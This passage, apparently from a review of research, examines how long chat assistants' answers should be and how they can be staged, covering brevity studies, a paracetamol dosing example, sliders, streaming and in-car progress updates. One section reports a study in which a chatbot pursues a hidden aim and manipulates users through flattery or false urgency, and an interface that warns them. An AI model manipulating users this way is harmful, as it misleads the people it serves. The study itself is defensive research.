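In Japanese, the instruction raised the share of brief replies from 0% to 82%. Qi concludes that strong models can write brief replies but struggle to judge when to use them. The results support the first claim but only part of the second. GPT-5.4 never chose brevity unprompted, but the results don't show whether it can choose well once told the rule. Every test moment called for a brief reply, so a model that answered "I see" to everything would have scored 100%. A fair test would include moments when "I see" would be a poor reply, such as when the client asks a direct question or mentions a danger.

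The judges scored quality using criteria from earlier research that reward comprehensiveness. They gave GPT-5.4's long replies almost full marks and marked down the counsellors' own words. A developer who trained a model on these scores would probably teach it to reply at length where a counsellor would say little. Training on examples from human counsellors seems to help, though unevenly. One Japanese model trained on them replied briefly in 83% of the test moments and one Chinese model in 13%, while two Chinese models trained on AI-written dialogues almost never did. No clients took part, so it is unknown whether people would find a bare "I see" from a chatbot comforting.

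### Brevity and accuracy

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) argues that limits on length can make large models more accurate. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems, or 7.7%. Hakim then reran those problems on three small and four larger models, with a limit of 50 words for maths and 10 for reading comprehension. The larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

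The effect varied with the type of problem. The table gives the small models' lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where the larger models were ahead.

| Test | Problems | Lead without a limit | Lead with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| Science and technology | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| Basic science | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| Common sense | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

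Hakim argues that large models elaborate until they introduce errors, and that reading comprehension is an exception because the model has to connect several sentences. The larger models' typical output did fall from 197 tokens to 78, but the two reversals in the paper's title are based on 24 problems. Hakim picked the larger models partly for their tendency to overthink, and so calls the overall narrowing of the gap an upper bound.

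The choice of problems is a more serious weakness. Large models had done badly on all 115, and small models had done well. Some of that pattern must be due to chance and would be unlikely to recur with a new prompt. Almost any change of wording would therefore tend to raise the large models' scores on these problems and lower the small models' scores, which is what happened. Hakim would need a prompt that changed the wording without changing the length of the answers to separate this effect from that of the length limit.

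A gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of problems adds 2 points to the overall score, and a loss of 2.2 points on the other 1,370 problems would cancel it. The experiment is good evidence that brevity can help on some problems, but it gives no reason to expect better answers in general.

*Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark in English, French and Spanish, includes a test of how well models refute conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and common misconceptions. Instructions to be concise made models worse at this.

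Both findings can hold because the tasks need different amounts of text. A school maths problem contains all the information needed to solve it, and once the model has the right answer, further words can only add mistakes. A question based on a false belief needs a correction as well as an answer. Suppose someone asks what year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity and wants only the year. Answering "1921" fits the limit but confirms the mistake. "1921, but for the photoelectric effect" adds five words and corrects it. A ten-word limit leaves room for the correction, though a model told to be brief may still omit it.

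The larger models in Hakim's experiment reasoned in the answer, so limiting its length also limited their reasoning. Many current models reason before they answer, and OpenAI gives developers separate settings for reasoning and verbosity. A model can therefore reason at length and still give a short answer, which may reduce both the harm and the benefit of a word limit in maths. This does not help the person who asked about Einstein if the correction appears only in the hidden reasoning.

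### Cutting an answer about a medicine

Suppose an adult in Britain asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache. The invented 300-word answer below is divided into passages so that each can be judged separately.

| Passage | Words | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Headaches can be really unpleasant, so it's understandable that you want relief. Paracetamol is one of the most widely used painkillers in the world, and it's a good choice for many people. | 32 | Cut |
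| The usual dose for adults is one or two 500 mg tablets, up to four times in 24 hours. Leave at least four hours between doses, and don't take more than eight tablets in 24 hours. | 36 | Keep |
| Scientists still don't fully understand how paracetamol works, but it seems to act mainly in the brain and spinal cord. Unlike ibuprofen and aspirin, it does little to reduce inflammation. | 30 | Cut |
| It comes as tablets, capsules, a liquid and tablets that dissolve in water. You can take it with or without food, and it usually starts to work within an hour. | 30 | Cut |
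| Many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, so check the label of anything else you are taking. Taking two such products together can easily push you over the limit. | 30 | Keep |
| Speak to a pharmacist before taking it if you weigh less than 50 kg, regularly drink a lot of alcohol, or have ever had liver or kidney problems, because the usual dose may be too high for you. | 38 | Keep |
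| Too much paracetamol can cause serious liver damage, sometimes before you feel ill. If you take more than the limit, get medical help straight away, even if you feel well. | 30 | Keep if possible |
| You could also try drinking water, resting in a dark room, eating something if you have skipped a meal, taking a break from screens or holding a cool cloth to your forehead. | 32 | Cut |
| In short, paracetamol is safe and effective for most adults when they follow the instructions on the packet. Would you like me to explain how it compares with ibuprofen, or put together a headache diary to help you spot your likely triggers? | 42 | Cut |

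The five passages marked "cut" contain 166 words of reassurance, background, alternatives and repetition. Some of it is useful, but nobody needs it to take the tablets safely. Of the other four passages, three fit into exactly 60 words with tighter wording:

> Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times in 24 hours, at least four hours apart, and never more than eight tablets in 24 hours. You shouldn't take anything else containing paracetamol, including many cold and flu remedies. You should ask a pharmacist first if you weigh under 50 kg, drink heavily or have liver or kidney problems.

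The warning in the second sentence must stay, although the user asked only about the dose. Someone with a headache may also have a cold and take a remedy for it without knowing that it contains paracetamol. The maximum of eight tablets is safe only if it includes all the paracetamol the person takes. An instruction to answer only the question would probably remove this warning, and so would a cap that stopped the text after 30 words.

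The advice about overdose doesn't fit within a 60-word limit. "If you take more than that, get medical help at once, even if you feel well" has 16 words and takes about four seconds to read. Reaching a round number is a poor reason to leave it out, so a sensible limit for this answer is nearer 80 words than 60.

### Choosing a limit

The example suggests basing the limit on the content. Someone who knows the subject lists what the answer must contain, writes it plainly and sets the limit a little above the resulting length. If the limit is set first, the model determines what to leave out, and the user can't see what is missing.

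A pharmacist would not need most of the paracetamol answer, while a beginner may need terms explained, as in the Gemini rewrites. How much room to leave for exceptions depends on the stakes. The limits in this table are suggestions, and the last column separates evidence from judgement.

| Situation | Reasonable limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact | One sentence, with room to correct a mistaken question | Tests on models only |
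| Help with writing or an argument | Enough text to use, on one topic at a time | 24 people found single sentences hard work; the limit on topics is judgement |
| A beginner's question | A short explanation with definitions and an example | An experiment supports explaining terms; the evidence on length comes from logs |
| An expert's narrow question | The answer and any exception, without definitions | Judgement, based on cognitive load theory |
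| Someone describing their distress | A few words while they are still talking, and more when they ask for help or may be in danger | Tests on models, not clients; the exception is judgement |
| Medicine, law or large sums of money | Whatever the required warnings need, and little else | Judgement |

Neither these experiments nor the small study that seemed to favour medium-length answers supports a particular word limit. A company can test a limit by giving some of its users the short answer and others the long one. For the paracetamol answer, it could ask both groups ten minutes later whether they can also take a cold remedy.

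## Answers given in stages or adjusted by the reader

Staged output delivers an answer in parts, so readers can skip detail they don't need. It therefore has to leave out less than an answer with a length limit. For example, the answer about the wool jumper could show its 40 words of advice above a button marked "Cashmere and merino", which most owners would never need to press.

Chat products and research prototypes stage their answers in several ways.

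| Form | What appears first | What brings the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Expandable detail | A short answer | The reader opens a section or asks for more |
| One step at a time | The first step of an explanation | The reader presses "next" |
| Complexity control | A version at a middle level | The reader moves a slider, and another version replaces it |
| Progress reports | What the assistant is doing or has found | The assistant reaches the next step of a long task |
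| Streaming | The first few words | The model keeps writing |

Expandable detail can reduce how much somebody reads. Streaming spreads the same text over time, and progress reports may add to it.

### Progressive disclosure

Interface designers use the term progressive disclosure for showing the few things most people need and keeping the rest one step away. A print window might show the printer and the number of copies, with paper trays and colour profiles behind a "More settings" button. The window is the same for everybody, so its designer can work out in advance which settings people rarely use, but a chat model has to select what to hold back each time it answers.

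Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, applied the idea to explaining algorithms. They built a web page called E-meter that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating. In the first of two studies, 100 people used both versions, half starting with each. Participants expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours were distracting and disrupted the simple ideas they had formed about how the system worked.

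E-meter's ratings were off by about 16 points out of 100 on average, so the coloured words could reveal many mistakes. Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, even though it hides possible errors. This may make a system easier to learn, but it could also encourage overreliance. A chat answer could encourage overreliance in the same way if its reasons for doubt are in a section the reader doesn't open.

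### Checking a solution one step at a time

Showing an explanation in steps might help people find errors in it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 125 people to one of four formats. Each person judged ten worked solutions to school maths problems and, if a solution was wrong, had to identify the faulty step.

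One problem is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A correct solution is to convert the width to 5 feet and the length to 10 feet, then multiply them to get 50. Someone checking this solution has to remember the 5 feet while working out the length.

The ordinary format gave the whole solution as text. The interactive text version showed one step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back. Two other interactive versions presented the solution as lines of simplified code or as a diagram.

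| Format | Errors found | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 60 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

People found more errors with every interactive format, and took slightly less time. Keeping the numbers in view may matter more than hiding the next step. The interactive formats kept the problem beside the solution, summarised the problem's key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. The code version didn't hide the later steps, yet people found slightly more errors with it than with text shown one step at a time. Testing a version with the summary and colours but all the steps visible would help to separate the two effects.

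The researchers drew the solutions from a pool of 450 wrong ones and 50 right ones, so the results provide little evidence on whether these formats would make people reject correct answers, which are far more common in ordinary use. Readers also have everything they need to check a solution in school maths. No arrangement of steps would help the owner of a wool jumper notice a false statement about cashmere if nothing else on the screen contradicted it.

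### A slider for complexity

A chat assistant often lacks information about what the reader already knows, and a complexity control lets the reader adjust the answer to fit. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) compared an ordinary chat interface with one that had a complexity slider for each answer. The slider had five positions, ranging from college student to senior researcher, and when a participant moved it, the interface highlighted the sentences that had changed. The 16 participants, mostly academics in science and technology, spent 15 minutes with each interface, exploring subjects they knew little about.

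Thirteen participants liked the flexibility. Seven typed the level they wanted into their prompts, including four who hadn't yet seen the slider. Those four are probably better evidence of a need than the praise, since people tend to be polite about a prototype when its makers interview them.

Ten participants wanted the levels to be more distinct, so Panigrahi and August tested whether models could answer each of 98 science questions at five steadily more complex levels. A model succeeded on a question only if the measure being tested rose at every step from level 1 to level 5. One measure was jargon, the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on jargon, succeeding on 46% of questions. When the measure was the number of separate facts, it succeeded on 33%.

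If jargon were equally likely to rise or fall at each step, the chance of four rises in a row would be

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

or about 6%. Claude did much better than that, but a reader who moved the slider down to escape jargon would sometimes get more of it. The top of the scale was the least reliable part, with jargon rising between levels 4 and 5 for only 55% of questions. Length was easier to control. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers got longer at every step for 99% of questions. Newer models may separate the levels better, but in these tests the slider was a more dependable control for length than for difficulty.

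A beginner may need an answer that is simpler but longer. Twelve of the 16 participants wanted less complex answers to be shorter, yet explaining terms takes extra words, as in the Gemini rewrites. A slider that runs from short and simple to long and technical can't offer a long, simple explanation. Separate controls for length and assumed knowledge could, but they would give users another setting to think about. The study didn't test comprehension, so it is unknown whether participants understood more with the slider or only liked having it.

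### Summaries built from the reader's questions

Readers can also shape a text by asking questions before the model writes it. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 US adults who had no medical training. Each read six plain-language summaries of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question. Experts had written three of the summaries, which were the same for every reader. For each of the other three, the participant asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about the review's abstract, and the model then wrote a summary based on the conversation.

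Participants scored an average of 9.83 on comprehension questions in the interactive condition and 9.03 in the fixed one. Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with the interactive summaries and 13 did worse. Participants also rated the interactive summaries higher on all nine aspects of quality, including clarity of explanation and fit with their needs. But participants' ratings had almost no relation to their comprehension scores.

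Chan and colleagues point out that the two kinds of summary also differed in length and writing style, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the questions. In the interactive condition, participants also discussed the abstract before reading the summary, which gave them a second look at the material. Everybody read the fixed summaries first, so practice could have helped too. But practice is a less likely explanation, because scores didn't rise steadily within either condition and jumped when the interactive summaries began.

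To look for drawbacks of tailoring, the researchers had five models write summaries based on the participants' survey profiles or earlier requests, then used an AI judge to check them. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model knew about the reader | Reader's questions covered | Claims supported by the abstract | Added explanations supported by medical extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
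| Nothing | 42.5% | 97.6% | 64.2% |
| A profile, as a list | 56.4% | 95.2% | 50.9% |
| The same profile, as a first-person story | 55.7% | 92.3% | 48.8% |

Tailored summaries covered more of what readers had asked, but more of their added explanations lacked support. The judge compared each explanation with only five extracts from the medical literature, so an unsupported one could still be true. Tailoring also introduced or strengthened a bias about a protected group in 6.5% of summaries by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when it was given the reader's profile as a story. The judge found no such cases for the two GPT models.

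The drawbacks in the table were measured on different summaries from the ones participants read, so they can't be compared directly with the gain in comprehension. In the reading experiment itself, five people scored more than a point lower with the interactive summaries, and some of their conversations had introduced speculation or drifted from the main findings. Someone who keeps asking whether a treatment works for migraine may get a summary about migraine even if the review was mainly about something else.

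### Updates during a long task

Giving an answer in stages can help even when it adds words. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (*What Are You Doing?*, 2026) tested an in-car voice assistant that takes up to 45 seconds to carry out a request. The 45 participants, all recruited through one car company, sat in a mock-up and read eight requests aloud. One request was for the fastest route to a person whose address was in an email, with a charging stop if the battery would run low.

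For half of the requests, the screen showed "I am planning" and the assistant stayed silent until it gave a full answer. For the other half, it spoke about every five seconds to report each step, such as finding the contact and then the address, and ended with a short summary. Both versions finished at the same time. In the printed script for the Bergheim request, the updates and summary total about 75 words, versus 50 for the single answer.

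With the updates, participants' average load rating fell by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, although the researchers had expected it to rise. Participants also trusted the assistant slightly more and rated it about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale, even though it took exactly as long.

*Effects of Intermediate Feedback from Agentic LLM In-Car Assistants During Multi-Step Processing* (2026) shows that most of the fall in load came from lower frustration, while mental demand and time pressure did not differ significantly. The updates therefore seem to have made waiting less annoying without clearly freeing working memory. They may also have made the information easier to take in, since the closing summary had only about 20 words. One participant said "a complete dump is harder to absorb", but the study did not test what participants remembered.

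The experiment also compared updates with near silence, which is easy to improve on. An assistant that said "still working" every few seconds might have reduced frustration just as much, but the experiment didn't test one. In interviews, participants wanted fewer updates once an assistant had proved reliable, and some wanted a single summary when they had music on or a passenger beside them. Most wanted checks along the way for riskier actions, such as sending an email.

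Participants in the experiment used a mouse to keep a simulated car in its lane, so the results may understate how much listening burdens drivers in traffic. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) tested drivers on real roads. Talking with Google's Gemini Live put about as much load on them as a hands-free phone call, and more than following directions on a screen.

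### Text that appears as it is written

Most chat products stream their answers, so people can start reading before the model has finished. Streaming also changes how good the text seems. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote for one. When a visitor asked a question the model had already answered, the site sometimes reused the stored answer to save money. A random draw determined whether the visitor saw a new answer stream in or a stored one appear almost at once, typically in 0.3 seconds.

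Visitors voted on 265 of the stored texts in both streamed and all-at-once form. Excluding ties, the same texts won 57% of their votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared all at once. When a text appeared all at once, voters were also 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

The wording was identical, so the two forms were equally accurate and complete. The votes measure how visitors judged the text, not what they understood. The descriptions were optional tags that voters chose when voting, and nobody asked them how likely a particular claim was to be true.

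There are two plausible explanations, with different consequences for overreliance. Streamed text may be easier to follow, which could help readers notice mistakes, or it may look as if more work went into it, which would make wrong answers more convincing too. Chen and colleagues can't tell these apart, but they cite an experiment by Jin and Gong (2026) in which people accepted text more readily when it appeared word by word than line by line, though the advantage shrank when they needed to understand the content. Many of the repeated questions on compar:IA were very simple, such as asking for the capital of France, so the effect may differ in size for harder ones.

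Adding a delay doesn't seem to help. Among streamed answers, a longer wait brought no detectable gain in votes. When the first answers took twice as long, visitors were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from an average of 23%. This is a problem for answers that give more detail only on request, because the reader may have to wait again for each part.

### Details that readers don't open

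Staging can also fail when people don't open the useful part. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat interface that warns users when an AI is trying to manipulate them, for example through flattery or false urgency. The first prototype had a panel beside the conversation that listed every tactic detected so far, with definitions and excerpts. In interviews with 12 people who tried it, the researchers found that participants rarely used the panel and felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. But they noticed short tags beneath individual messages and opened explanations attached to the message they were reading.

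In the final design, which has no panel, every user sees a notice in the middle of the screen after the chatbot's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. The explanations and a summary of the conversation are optional. In an experiment with 488 people, the beliefs of those who had the interface shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden aim than those of people who had no warnings.

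That is strong evidence for the interface as a whole, but the experiment didn't compare it with the full panel, so the case for layers depends on the 12 interviews. The tags were also unusually reliable because the chatbot supplied its planned tactics to the interface. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, their AI classifier's labels hardly matched those of human annotators. An ordinary assistant that stages its answers has a similar problem, since it must decide which caveat is essential for a particular reader.

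Hiding the wrong part of an answer could harm readers. Suppose the assistant in the paracetamol example gives the dose but puts the 13-word warning about cold remedies behind a "Show more" button. This would save each reader about three seconds. In the experiment with the invented assistant Theta, 61% of participants never clicked on a source link. If people opened the warning equally rarely, 61 of every 100 who were also taking a cold remedy would miss it.

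### When hiding detail saves time

For material that is safe to hide, the saving depends on how many people want it. Let D be the time needed to read the detail, c the time needed to get it, and p the share of readers who want it. Showing everything costs each reader D. Hiding the detail costs p × (c + D) on average, which is less whenever

p < D/(c + D)

The long answer about the jumper has 560 more words than the short one, and they take about 141 seconds to read. If asking for them takes 15 seconds, hiding them saves time on average unless more than 90% of readers want them. Hiding a 4-second sentence behind a 2-second click saves time only if fewer than two-thirds of readers want it, and making them ask for it in a 15-second message saves time only if fewer than about a fifth do. It therefore makes sense to hide long explanations that few readers need, but usually not a short exception.

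The calculation assumes that people open everything they need and nothing else, and that the detail comes in a single block. If the assistant divides the detail into many small parts, people must make the effort to ask for each one, as they did with the chatbot limited to single sentences.

### Knowing that there is more to ask

Readers can ask for more only if they know what is missing. Someone who doesn't know that many cold remedies contain paracetamol has no reason to ask about them, or to expect that information behind a button marked "Show more". "Taking a cold remedy too?" would be a better label because it names the topic of the hidden text. If the risk is serious, it is better still to show the warning itself without requiring a click.

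The same weakness appears when people use a chatbot to find data. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants liked being able to ask a chatbot once and get an answer, without having to find the right dashboard view and remember values. But this benefit seemed to depend on whether they could state the request clearly enough for the chatbot to act on it. A dashboard takes more work to search, but it also shows information the user hadn't thought to request. An assistant can partly make up for this by asking a clarifying question or briefly listing what it left out.

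Online learners also seem to like short answers that they can expand. *LearnMate^2* (2026) describes a study-support system that starts with a limited amount of course content and outside material, then lets learners open more. Participants valued this arrangement, but the finding doesn't show that it helped them learn more. The researchers suggest labelling the further material by its origin, so that students can tell course content from less reliable sources before opening it. These labels would give students some of the information that source links provide while they are choosing what to read next.

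### Structure in a long conversation

During a long task, an assistant also has to decide when to raise a new subject. Lepine and colleagues propose assistants that detect when a conversation has become persistently disorderly, limit the spread of new topics and restore structure. For example, such an assistant might help a finance professional finish working out the discount rate before offering a section on industry trends, instead of putting both in one reply.

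Their study did not test this design, which is inferred from the finding that unrequested changes of subtask were associated with lower grades. The same study also gives a reason not to withhold too much, since people who used more AI content tended to get higher grades. An assistant that withheld industry trends might make the conversation more orderly but lead to a worse valuation.

Whether an offer of more detail helps or interrupts may depend on its timing. Lepine and colleagues cite work by Pu and colleagues in which unprompted suggestions from programming assistants reduced the time people spent interpreting information but disrupted their work more often. In other research they review, help was more consistently useful at the end of a subtask than after a pause, because someone who has stopped typing may be reading or thinking. A valuation assistant would probably do better to mention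 industry trends after the user has settled the discount rate than while they are still working it out.
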